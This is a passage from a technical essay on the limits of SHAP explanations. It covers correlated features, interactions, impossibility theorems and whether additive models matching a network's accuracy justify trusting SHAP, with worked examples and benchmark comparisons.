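With correlated features, the variances of the pure effects no longer add up to the variance of the output. For f = x₁, they are 1, ρ² and ρ², but the output has a variance of only 1. Enouen and Liu instead use the Sobol' covariance from earlier work on sensitivity analysis:

C_S = Cov(f, f_S)

These covariances always sum to the variance of f, and with independent features they equal the variances V_S. With correlated features, they can be negative. Enouen and Liu call an interaction synergy if its covariance is positive and redundancy if it is negative. In f = x₁, the pair has a covariance of −ρ², so its interaction is redundancy. SHAP divides each interaction equally among its features, whichever kind it is, so the scores don't show which kind is present.

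The running example, x₁ + x₁·x₂, contains both. With the same two normal features, its Sobol' covariances follow in three steps:

1. The average output given x₁ is x₁ + ρ·x₁², which has a variance of 1 + 2ρ². This is the covariance of the first feature's pure effect with f.
2. The average output given x₂ is ρ·x₂ + ρ·x₂², which has a variance of 3ρ². This is the covariance for the second feature.
3. The total variance is 2 + ρ², so the interaction's covariance is (2 + ρ²) − (1 + 2ρ²) − 3ρ² = 1 − 4ρ².

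The interaction therefore changes from synergy to redundancy when the correlation passes 1/2 in either direction, although the model hasn't changed.

The interaction can affect the best GAM-1 even when the covariance is zero. The best GAM-1 keeps x₁ and approximates the product x₁·x₂ with equal multiples of x₁² and x₂², plus a constant. Its mean squared error is (1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²).

| Correlation | Variance of output | Sobol' covariance of interaction | Error of best GAM-1 | Share of variance missed |
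|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 2.64 | −1.56 | 0.08 | 3% |

The GAM-1 improves because x₁x₂ = ½(x₁² + x₂²) − ½(x₁ − x₂)². It can represent the first term, which is a sum of single-feature functions, and the second term is small when the features usually have similar values.

Adding an interaction term to a model can never increase the smallest possible error, so Enouen and Liu warn against reading a negative covariance as a sign that the interaction makes the model worse. They know of no equivalent of the Sobol' index that predicts how much a given interaction would improve an additive model when features are correlated.

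### The case for interventional SHAP

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that the conditional rule is a mistake. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the model. The numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relationships in the outside world, so the interventional rule is the right way to find the effect of any one number. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's practical approximation was right and the conditional expectation it approximated was wrong. They wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately.

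Their experiments add little to this argument because they defined the correct attribution for a linear model as a feature's weight times its distance from its average, which is exactly the interventional SHAP value. They compared both kinds of score with this definition, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of human activity, and the interventional scores were more accurate.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right rule depends on the purpose. They recommend interventional SHAP for a rejected loan applicant who wants to know how the bank's model works. In a test on data from the lender LendingClub, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

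This result was also close to guaranteed, because the model was a logistic regression and setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly the size of its interventional score. Still, the test measures something an applicant might care about, and changing a feature the model ignores can't help them get a loan.

### The case for conditional SHAP

The main objection to the interventional rule is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and x₁ is 2. In real data, x₂ would fall between 0.4 and 2.8 about 95% of the time. Interventional SHAP draws x₂ without regard to x₁, so about two-thirds of its draws fall outside that range. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that the model must extrapolate to such inputs because it was trained on little or no data like them.

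Enouen and Liu therefore prefer the conditional rule. They reply to Janzing and colleagues that causing a model's prediction to change is different from causing the real outcome to change, and that scientists usually care about the outcome.

Chen and colleagues agree when the goal is biological discovery. They took the activity levels of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional SHAP, because the conditional scores also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Changing the model to an elastic net can have a similar effect, because it tends to share weight among correlated features and so spreads the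 credit even under interventional SHAP.

Credit for unused features can also help an auditor. A lender might remove a protected attribute from its model but keep a postcode that stands in for it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this indirect influence, and says the conditional rule can detect it but the interventional rule can't. Chen and colleagues left body-mass index out of a model of five-year mortality and found that the conditional rule still gave it credit. They add that an auditor could also look for such proxies with a simple correlation analysis.

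Strong correlation can make this credit almost useless for telling features apart. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) tested a function of three features alongside a fourth that had no effect on the output. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, all four had similarly large standalone effects under the conditional rule. At the input they explained, where every feature is 1, the exact values are about 6.5 for each feature in the function and 6.4 for the irrelevant one.

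Both sides are right about what their preferred scores measure. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant", including functional and statistical irrelevance, and treats none of them as universally correct. If f = x₁ and x₂ is correlated with x₁, then x₂ is functionally irrelevant because changing it never changes the output, but statistically relevant because it helps predict the output. Readers need to know which value function a SHAP plot uses to tell which kind of relevance it shows.

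*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise, which keeps the interventional rule but restricts it to realistic inputs.

### How the choice affects the additive limit

Under the interventional rule, SHAP's limit comes from interactions in the model, but these may occur only at inputs that never arise. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are fair coin flips worth +1 or −1 that always match. The model x₁·x₂ then outputs 1 for every real input, as a constant would. When only one feature is known, the interventional value is 0, because half of the draws for the other feature produce a mismatched pair and an output of −1. Both SHAP scores are 0, so they predict 1 for each one-feature coalition and miss by 1. Under the conditional rule, every coalition has a value of 1, which the scores predict correctly.

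Under the conditional rule, SHAP can be less than fully faithful even when the model is additive. For f = x₁ at (1, 1) with ρ = 0.8, the scores predict 0.6 when only x₁ is known, but the true value is 1. When only x₂ is known, they predict 0.4, but the true value is 0.8. A GAM-1 fits this model perfectly, so the errors come from the correlation rather than from a limit of additive models.

The running example shows both effects. These are the values at (1, 1) with ρ = 0.8, where the average output is 0.8:

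| Known feature | Interventional value | SHAP's prediction | Conditional value | SHAP's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

With independent features, the SHAP scores' predictions at this input were off by 0.5. With correlated features, they are off by 0.9 under the interventional rule and 0.3 under the conditional rule, while the share of variance that the best GAM-1 fails to explain drops from 50% to 3%. An accurate GAM-1 therefore does not guarantee that SHAP scores predict coalitions well under either rule. A large error in the best GAM-1 is more informative, because a model that no GAM-1 can match on real data must have interactions under both rules.

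Giles Hooker's 2007 decomposition for dependent features keeps a closer link with additive models. It requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features. For f = x₁, it returns only x₁. For any model with two features, the interaction is exactly the residual of the best GAM-1, so its variance equals the GAM-1's error, as it does when features are independent. With more features, this equality can fail because an interaction between x₁ and x₂ may still be correlated with x₃.

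*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) builds Shapley values by dividing each of Hooker's terms equally among its features, and applies the method to black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Enouen and Liu consider this decomposition the most interesting alternative to the conditional one, but object that its terms have little intuitive meaning and that the full calculation is rarely practical for more than a few features.

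## Are interactions the only thing that limits SHAP?

SHAP can leave a reader uncertain about how a model behaves even when the model has only one feature, and therefore no interactions or correlated features to cause the problem. Some of the best-known negative results about SHAP don't depend on either, so they would still hold if every model were additive.

### Three curves with the same score

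Suppose that x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and that we want to explain a prediction at x = ½. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Output for x below 0 | Output for x of 0 or more | Effect of raising x from ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | x | x | output rises |
| Falling | 1 + 3x | 1 − x | output falls |
| Flat | ½ + 2x | ½ | no change |

All three output ½ at x = ½ and average 0 overall, so x has a SHAP value of ½ in each. We can't tell from that value how the output would change if x increased.

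Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any attribution method has this problem if it is linear and complete, which is their term for locally accurate. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem applies to questions about moving one feature a short distance from its current value. In recourse, the question is whether a person should raise or lower a feature to get a better result, and the test compares the model's average output just above the current value with its average just below. The test for spurious features checks whether the output changes at all when the feature moves.

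A reader who sees a score of ½ can't tell the rising model from the falling one. If they answer "rising" with probability p, they are right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling one with probability 1 − p. These two probabilities sum to 1, as they would if the reader ignored the score and tossed a weighted coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class of possible models is rich enough, no test based on the scores at one input can beat that sum in the worst case.

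A rich enough class contains models that bend near the input and compensate elsewhere, as the falling and flat models do. Neural networks are easily rich enough, but linear models aren't. If the model is w·x, the score at x = ½ is w/2, so it reveals the slope. The theorem therefore doesn't mean SHAP is no better than a coin toss on typical models. A reader with good reason to believe a model is nearly linear can do much better.

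The results of You et al. on insertion and deletion errors answer a different question from those of Bilodeau et al. You et al. measure how well scores can describe one known function, and the errors vanish if that function is additive. Bilodeau et al. ask what a reader can infer about an unknown function, and additivity doesn't help with that. You et al. describe their own results as bleaker because they concern very simple functions, while Bilodeau et al. assume complex ones, but that comparison overlooks this difference.

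### Scores along a feature

Enouen and Liu accept the theorem but reply that it establishes nothing about interactions, because the full trace can answer questions about changing only one feature. In the example, the scores at x = 0.6 are 0.6 for the rising model, 0.4 for the falling one and 0.5 for the flat one. Comparing each with the score of ½ at x = ½ shows whether the model rises, falls or stays flat.

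They add that a SHAP value is a height, not a slope, so it is a mistake to test it as if it were a gradient. In a GAM-1, the slope of a feature's score as that feature varies equals the slope of the model, but this no longer holds when features interact. In the running example with x₂ = −1, switching x₁ from −1 to 1 raises the score of x₁ by 1 but leaves the output at 0.

The reply is right about the cause, but it gives little reason to use SHAP for such questions. Computing the scores at x = 0.6 includes running the model with every feature known, and that run alone shows whether the output went up. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding what you want to know and then running the model on the inputs that would answer it.

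### When is an explanation informative?

The linear example suggests that the value of a single explanation depends on what the reader already knows about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, build a general test on this idea. (They first released the paper as *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.) The test has four steps:

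1. Start with the class of models that the reader considers possible.
2. Keep the models that make the observed prediction at the input.
3. Of these, keep the models that also have the observed explanation there.
4. Compare the complexity of the sets from steps 2 and 3. The explanation is informative if step 3 made the set less complex.

Ruling out a few models isn't enough to make the class less complex. A decision tree's output changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at an input rules out only the trees with a step exactly there, and the remaining class is as complex as before.

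The measure of complexity is Rademacher complexity, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains as a class's ability to fit random labels. Each of n randomly drawn inputs is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin flip. A function's score is the average of label times output, and the complexity is the expected value of the best score in the class. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class with only one function has a complexity of 0, and a class that can fit every labelling has a complexity of 1. With two inputs, the class of constant functions has a complexity of ½, because the best constant scores 1 when the labels agree and 0 when they differ.

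Günther and colleagues apply the test to interventional SHAP and decision trees with outputs between −1 and 1. If the trees can have any depth, SHAP is uninformative. The scores at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with the one explained. When features are continuous, randomly drawn inputs almost never share an exact value. We can therefore do the following:

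1. Take any tree with the right SHAP scores, and draw random inputs with random labels.
2. Put a tiny box around each input and change the tree's output there to match the label.
3. Adjust the tree slightly somewhere else to restore its average output.

The new tree fits every label and has the same scores as before, so knowing the scores hasn't reduced the complexity at all. (The paper states the result for every tree, but a tree that always outputs 1 is an exception. Its scores reveal that the average output is 1, which only a constant model can achieve.)

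If the trees have a maximum depth, SHAP is informative for large enough n. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and fitting some labellings takes all of them, which leaves none for adjusting the tree's average output. The SHAP scores reveal that average, so they rule out some trees that could otherwise fit those labels.

This positive result is limited because the proof uses only the sum of the scores. A method that gave every feature an equal share of the same total would also pass, and so would reporting the model's average prediction. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and they leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

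### Why additivity isn't enough

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is also uninformative for additive models whose curves are trees of any depth, even though additive models should be its best case because its scores recover their curves. A single score fixes only the difference between the curve's height at the input and its average height. Everywhere else, the curve can jump up and down to fit random labels as long as it keeps that average. The rising, falling and flat models are a small example of the same freedom.

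This weakens one half of Enouen and Liu's practical check, the advice to trust SHAP where a GAM matches the original model's accuracy. A match is evidence that interactions don't matter much, but one explanation still gives a reader only one point on each curve.

Explaining more inputs doesn't automatically help either. For trees of any depth, the same construction works for any finite number of explained inputs. This doesn't contradict the recovery theorem or the plot in which SHAP scores traced a commuting model's curve. Joining the dots in such a plot means assuming that the curve doesn't jump between them. That is often reasonable, and it amounts to assuming that the model is simple.

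Unlimited depth is also an extreme assumption, since every trained tree has a finite depth and its developer knows that depth. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such facts along with their explanations. They doubt that single-input explanations are suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act without this information.

### Relevant features that score zero

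Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) judge SHAP by a logical standard in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They look for minimal sets of features that, when held at their current values, guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise.

One of their examples is a classifier with three yes/no features that outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the exact SHAP values at two of them are:

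| Input | Output | Minimal sets that guarantee it | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | {x₁, x₂} | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |

At (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant but scores 0. At (1, 0, 1), x₃ is irrelevant but scores 1/8.

Interactions cause both mismatches. At (1, 1, 1), x₁ has no pure effect, and its shares of two interactions cancel, as in earlier examples. At (1, 0, 1), x₃ has a pure effect of 1/4 and an interaction of −1/4 with x₁. These cancel in the full prediction, but SHAP assigns x₃ only half of the interaction.

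An additive classifier of this kind couldn't produce either mismatch. If two yes/no features had separate effects on the output, their four combinations would give at least three different outputs, but the classifier can only output 0 or 1. So only one feature could affect the output. That feature would be relevant and have a non-zero score for every input, while all the others would be irrelevant and score 0.

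Enouen and Liu advise checking whether a score is zero at every input, which answers part of the criticism. The score of x₁ is 0 at (1, 1, 1) but −1/4 at (1, 0, 1), so a reader who follows this advice won't conclude that the model ignores x₁. The non-zero score of x₃ also correctly indicates that the model uses x₃ somewhere. But Huang and Marques-Silva are asking about a single prediction, and both scores are still misleading about that.

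A zero score doesn't always point to an interaction, either, as Enouen and Liu's additive cosine example showed.

Huang and Marques-Silva also found that the SHAP software almost never ranked features in the same order as the exact values. This problem comes from the software's approximations and would need a different fix.

### Limits that come from correlation

Correlation can make SHAP uninformative even for a simple class of models. Günther and colleagues consider two features that always have the same value, so all the data lie on the diagonal of a square. The possible models are constant on each cell of a known grid and have an average output of zero. Because the average is known, the sum of the two scores gives no information beyond the prediction. The difference between the scores depends on the cells in the same row or column as the input, and of these, only the input's own cell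 contains data. The scores therefore give no information about the model's predictions in other cells that contain data. When the data fill the whole square and the average isn't known in advance, SHAP is informative for grid models.

Correlation also creates suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both interventional and conditional SHAP among the methods that give them non-zero scores. Suppose x₁ is a thermometer reading, equal to the true temperature plus an unrelated error, and x₂ is the error alone. The additive model x₁ − x₂ gives the true temperature exactly. If the error averages zero, interventional SHAP gives x₂ a score of −x₂. This score correctly shows that the model depends on x₂, but it is not evidence that x₂ is statistically associated with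 the temperature.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- **Faithful:** it matches the order of importance in the trained model.
- **Stable:** it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

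They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated). The proof assumes that for two interchangeable features, some pair of about equally good models ranks them in opposite orders, which they call the Rashomon property. A stable and complete ranking must use one order for both models, so it is wrong about one of them.

For example, if x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99, the models f = x₁ and g = x₂ make nearly the same predictions, with a mean squared difference of 0.02. Interventional SHAP gives all the importance to x₁ for f and to x₂ for g. Conditional SHAP gives the two features nearly equal scores, but still ranks the one the model uses first.

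The proof is short because most of it follows directly from the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues argue that this property is hard to avoid when features play symmetrical roles, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

Their estimates of the size of the problem need further assumptions, such as that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. Under that assumption, when two features have correlation ρ, gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, gives the feature chosen first 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, or about 2.8 times when ρ is 0.8. The ratio is infinite for a lasso, which can drop the second feature altogether. Interactions can't explain this instability, because a lasso is a linear model. Averaging the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models makes reversals rare,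 but the averaged ranking leaves interchangeable features tied, so it is incomplete.

### Sorting the results by cause

We can identify the cause of each problem by simplifying the model and the data. If the problem occurs with a single feature, it comes from explaining too few inputs. If it occurs only with several features but goes away when they are independent, it comes from correlation. If it persists with independent features but goes away when the model is additive, it comes from interactions.

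| Result | Cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Bilodeau and colleagues: tests for recourse and spurious features can do no better than guessing | Single-point explanations | Running the model at nearby inputs |
| Günther and colleagues: scores are uninformative for deep trees, even in additive models | Single-point explanations | Knowing that the model is simple |
| Huang and Marques-Silva: relevant features can score zero and irrelevant ones can score above zero | Interactions | Reporting interactions separately |
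| Günther and colleagues: scores are uninformative when two features always match | Correlated features | Data that cover more combinations of values |
| *Explainable AI needs formalization*: features unrelated to the target get non-zero scores | Correlated features | Knowing how the features are related |
| Caraker and colleagues: importance rankings change with retraining | Correlated features | Averaging over many models and accepting ties |

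## How large is the gap in practice, and is it a sound test of SHAP?

Interactions limit SHAP only to the extent that real models use them. To estimate how much they do, Enouen and Liu compared the accuracy of additive models and neural networks trained on three datasets. They treat the gap in accuracy as a guide to how far to trust SHAP. That inference is questionable, because an additive model can be as accurate as a model that relies heavily on interactions, and SHAP can work well for many of a model's predictions even when no additive model is as accurate.

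### Bikes, trees and birds

The bike-sharing dataset gives hourly demand for bikes, along with 13 features such as time of day and weather. The tree-cover dataset gives the tree species on plots of land in Colorado, along with 11 features such as altitude and soil type. On each dataset, Enouen and Liu trained an ordinary neural network, a GAM-1, and an additive model with some automatically selected interactions. The larger additive model had terms for 20 groups of up to three features on the bike data, and for 50 groups of up to five on the tree data.

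The bird dataset contains over 6,000 photographs of 200 species. The unrestricted model was ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The additive version was a modified ResNet-50 that scores each small patch of the image separately and adds up the scores. Two larger versions score blocks of 2×2 or 3×3 neighbouring patches, so they can represent interactions within a block.

| Task | Measure | GAM-1 | Additive with interactions | Unrestricted network |
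|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike demand | Squared error as a share of variance (lower is better) | 17.4% | 6.23% | 6.59% |
| Tree species | Accuracy | 72.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Bird species | Accuracy | 33.2% | 45.8% (2×2), 46.8% (3×3) | 65.0% |
| Bird family | Accuracy | 53.7% | 66.3% (2×2), 66.8% (3×3) | 81.8% |

On the bike and tree data, adding a small set of interactions closed the gap and left the additive model slightly more accurate than the network. The best-known interaction in the bike data is between the hour and whether it is a working day. A GAM-1 has to use the same daily curve for Tuesdays and Sundays, although people travel at different times on those days. If the network and the GAM-1 were each as good as their form allows, the GAM-1 would miss about 12% of the variance in the network's predictions.

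The gap for the birds is much larger, and local interactions close only part of it. Moving from single patches to 2×2 blocks recovers 12.6 of the missing 31.8 points in species accuracy, but 3×3 blocks add just one more point. Enouen and Liu conclude that the ResNet relies on interactions between distant parts of the image or among many patches at once.

### Additive models on larger benchmarks

Broader comparisons on tabular data also find modest gaps, though few of them isolate the effect of interactions. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model, covering 430 real datasets. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more rows and features, but this advantage narrowed over time. Most of the networks were simple, and the literature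 search ended in November 2024, so the review leaves out the strongest current models.

Those models appear on the TabArena leaderboard, which gives each method an Elo rating. A 400-point lead means the higher-rated method has ten-to-one odds of doing better on a given dataset. The leaderboard's main additive entry is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from small decision trees. It normally includes some two-feature terms, so it is a GAM-2. In *TabArena* (2025), the best version of EBM scored 1,292 and the leader 1,569. *TabAbax* (2026) reports November 2026 results for 99 methods on 51 datasets, in which EBM scored 1,254 and the leader 1,957. By these ratings, EBM's chance of beating the leader on a given dataset fell from about 17% to 2%.

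Interactions can't explain most of that change. LightGBM, a tree-based method that can use interactions of any size, scored only 1,411 in the 2026 results. Many of the top methods are foundation models such as TabPFN, which are trained on large numbers of other datasets beforehand. EBM's deficit against LightGBM is a better guide to what EBM loses by leaving out larger interactions. That deficit corresponds to EBM losing on about 71% of datasets overall, 66% for classification and 89% for predicting a quantity. This comparison is still imperfect because the two methods also differ in other ways.

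Pairs of features seem to account for much of what a GAM-1 misses on tabular data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a GAM-2 built from smooth curves on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods for predicting quantities and 7th of 32 for classification. A version with only one-feature terms did worse on every dataset they tried, while adding three-feature terms brought no significant improvement in early experiments.

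A few well-chosen interactions may be enough. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) hid features from TabPFN, recorded how its predictions changed, and gave EBM the four interactions that turned up most often. On small regression datasets, with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features, EBM then had an average rank of 2.26 among six models. TabPFN averaged 1.63, and XGBoost, which is tree-based like EBM, averaged 3.30.

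Adding terms to a model can make it hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the two-feature surfaces in models like EBM are often too irregular to check against knowledge of the subject. A model that restricted every surface to a simple bump was still about as accurate as a standard GAM on six datasets.

### When a GAM matches the model's accuracy

Enouen and Liu say that SHAP is generally trustworthy on a dataset where a GAM easily matches the original model's accuracy. But accuracy compares each model with the right answers, and the two models may be similarly accurate in different ways.

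Suppose the right answer is always x₁ and the model is the running example, x₁ + x₁·x₂, with independent coin flips. The model has a mean squared error of 1, while a GAM-1 that outputs x₁ has an error of 0, so the GAM easily passes the test. Yet half of the model's variance comes from an interaction, and the SHAP scores are still off by 0.5 when used to predict the model's output from either feature alone.

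Bordt and von Luxburg found real classifiers like this. They measured how much a classifier relies on interactions with its average degree of interaction:

average degree = E[Σ |S|·|f_S|] / E[Σ |f_S|]

The sums run over all sets of features S, f_S is the pure effect of S under the interventional rule, and E averages over inputs. The average degree is the average number of features per effect, with more weight on larger effects. The running example has two effects of size 1, one with a single feature and one with two, so its average degree is 1.5. The parity of ten coin flips has an average degree of 10.

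They compared a GAM-1, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four datasets. The GAM-1 did fairly well on all of them, although a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the harder datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high average degree but tended to be less accurate than the GAM-1. It predicts by finding the most similar cases in the training data, and similarity depends on all the features together, whether or not their combination matters for the right answer. The scattered plot of SHAP values for age in an earlier section came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, so a GAM's higher accuracy is not evidence that such a classifier's SHAP values are easy to interpret.

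(A nearest-neighbour classifier can still be easy to explain in another way, as Bordt and von Luxburg point out. One can simply show the user the similar cases.)

Even when both models are accurate, their predictions may differ by more than either model's error. In the bike data, the network and the additive model with interactions have typical errors of 0.26 and 0.25 standard deviations. These figures are consistent with the models always erring in opposite directions, in which case their predictions would differ by 0.51 standard deviations and the mean squared difference would be 26% of the variance in demand. They are also consistent with the models always erring in the same direction, which would make the mean squared difference almost zero.

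### Do equally accurate models get the same scores?

Matching accuracy also doesn't guarantee that two models use the same features. When features are strongly correlated, as in an earlier example, two models can make nearly identical predictions while relying entirely on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) examines how often this happens in practice.

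The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. It then compared how each pair of models ranked the features by SHAP value, using only the test inputs where all five models predicted the same label (about 68%). Across 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. On census data, for example, a boosted-tree model's top features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age.

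Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation, even when models make the same predictions. The evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of comparisons.

The models agree only on labels, but SHAP usually explains the probability or the log-odds, and probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label. Two models with the same output at every possible input would have the same interventional SHAP values, whatever their type, because those values depend only on the function and the data. So the differences in the study must come from differences in output that don't change the label, from the way the software estimates the scores, or from the rule for removing features. The removal rule could well matter here, since the study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and these often remove features in different ways.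 The logistic regression was also less accurate, at 79.2% on average against 81.8% to 82.7% for the trees.

A second experiment was meant to rule out random variation in training. Boosted-tree models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, while a boosted-tree model and a logistic regression averaged 0.369. But a perfect correlation with no variation suggests that the seed had no effect and that the control compared identical models. The study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling. The effect of model type is less clear when training does involve chance. Pairs of neural networks had correlations below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons, not far from the 40% to 49% for pairs of different model types.

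The study doesn't isolate the effect of interactions either. Its main theorem states that the gap between trees and linear models disappears if the data contain no interactions. But their scores can differ even when every effect is additive, because trees can fit curves that linear models can't. The experiments didn't include a GAM-1 with flexible curves, which would have separated the effect of interactions from that of curvature.

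The remaining, more modest finding is that matching labels do not guarantee matching scores. The size of this effect probably depends on the explanation method, since the difference between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.261 with SHAP to 0.078 with LIME on five of the datasets. This finding is still a problem for the accuracy test, because a GAM that gets the same labels right as the original model may do so for different reasons.

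### When a GAM falls short

The other half of Enouen and Liu's advice is to be wary of SHAP when a GAM can't match the model. This is safer advice, but a gap in accuracy may reflect a badly trained GAM. That seems unlikely for the bike and tree data, where the same approach beat the ordinary network once it included a few interactions. It is harder to rule out for the bird images. A convolutional network such as ResNet applies the same filters across the whole image, so its additive version is probably more restricted than a true GAM-1, which could use a different function for each position. The additive version also had only a few thousand images to learn from.

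Enouen and Liu reply that their conclusions still hold, because methods such as FastSHAP would run into the same training difficulties. FastSHAP trains a network to output SHAP values directly, but that network takes the whole image as input, so its score for a patch can depend on all the other patches, unlike the additive model's score. Sampling can also estimate SHAP values without training any network to produce them. Difficulty in training an additive model therefore isn't evidence that the SHAP values are wrong.

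Even a perfectly trained GAM gives only an average over all inputs, and interactions may matter for just a few of them. Consider the model

f = x₁ + 3·x₁·x₂·x₃

where x₁ and x₂ are coin flips worth +1 or −1, and x₃ is an independent switch that is 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise. The best GAM-1 is x₁, which misses 47% of the variance. Here are the interventional SHAP values when x₁ and x₂ are both 1:

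| Switch | Share of inputs | Output | SHAP values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ | Error when predicting partial coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 90% | 1 | 1.05, 0.05, −0.10 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| On | 10% | 4 | 2.05, 1.05, 0.90 | 0.90 to 1.95 |

The errors are the same size for the other values of x₁ and x₂. A user who followed the accuracy test would distrust SHAP for every input, although SHAP explains nine in ten of them well and a useful warning would cover only the rest.

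SHAP can also reveal interactions that a GAM-1 misses. In Enouen and Liu's plot for the bike data, the SHAP values for the hour show that working days differ from other days, although they mix this pattern with other effects. The GAM-1 had nearly three times the network's error on this dataset, but a reader could find the main reason for this gap in the SHAP plot.

### Does SHAP throw away 20 points of accuracy?

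Enouen and Liu conclude from the bird results that, in some sense, "at least 20 percentage points of accuracy are being completely thrown away" by SHAP. The qualifier matters because of local accuracy: anyone who added each species' patch scores to its average output, then chose the species with the highest total, would recover the ResNet's 65.0% accuracy.

The 33.2% figure comes from a different procedure, which scores each patch only by its contents. SHAP's score for the same patch can change with the rest of the image. A reader would lose the 20 points only by turning SHAP scores into fixed rules, such as "a patch of red feathers always adds this much to the score for a cardinal", and using them to classify new birds.

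People do something similar when they draw one curve through a dependence plot for tabular data, so the GAM-1's error on the bike data is a reasonable estimate of what they would miss. But they rarely do this with images. They look at a heat map for one photograph and infer which parts of the bird mattered. One could measure how much this misleads them by hiding parts of that photograph and comparing the change in the ResNet's output with the change that the scores predict. The accuracy of a separately trained additive model doesn't measure this.

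Enouen and Liu also show that the SHAP heat maps for the ResNet look different from those for the additive models, and take this as strong evidence that SHAP smooths over the ResNet's interactions. However, the ResNet is right 65% of the time and the additive models less than half the time, so we would expect their explanations to differ even if every explanation were faithful.

The bird experiment is good evidence that this ResNet does something its additive version can't, but it doesn't establish how badly the SHAP heat maps describe what the ResNet does with any particular photograph.

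### Distilling the model's own predictions

A better test is to distil the GAM from the model's own predictions. Enouen and Liu mention this as an alternative, but they measure all their reported results against the right answers. Distillation detects the case where the right answer is x₁ and the model is x₁ + x₁·x₂, because the model's interaction adds to the GAM's error. It would detect the nearest-neighbour classifier for the same reason.

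Distillation on complete inputs doesn't test what the model does when features are missing, which SHAP also depends on. In the earlier example of two coin flips that always match, a constant GAM reproduces the model x₁·x₂ perfectly on real inputs, but interventional SHAP still makes errors because it also runs the model on mismatched pairs.

Performance on ordinary test data is a poor guide to how models behave on such artificial inputs. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a region of the data from training and then tested their GAM-2 and LightGBM on that region. The GAM-2 lost less of its accuracy (R²) than LightGBM did on 18 of 22 datasets, so two models that perform alike on familiar inputs can diverge on unfamiliar ones.

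The remedy is to include masked inputs, in which some features are missing. The GAM then has to match the value function for every coalition, by minimizing the average over inputs x and coalitions S of

[ v(x, S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ(xᵢ) ]²

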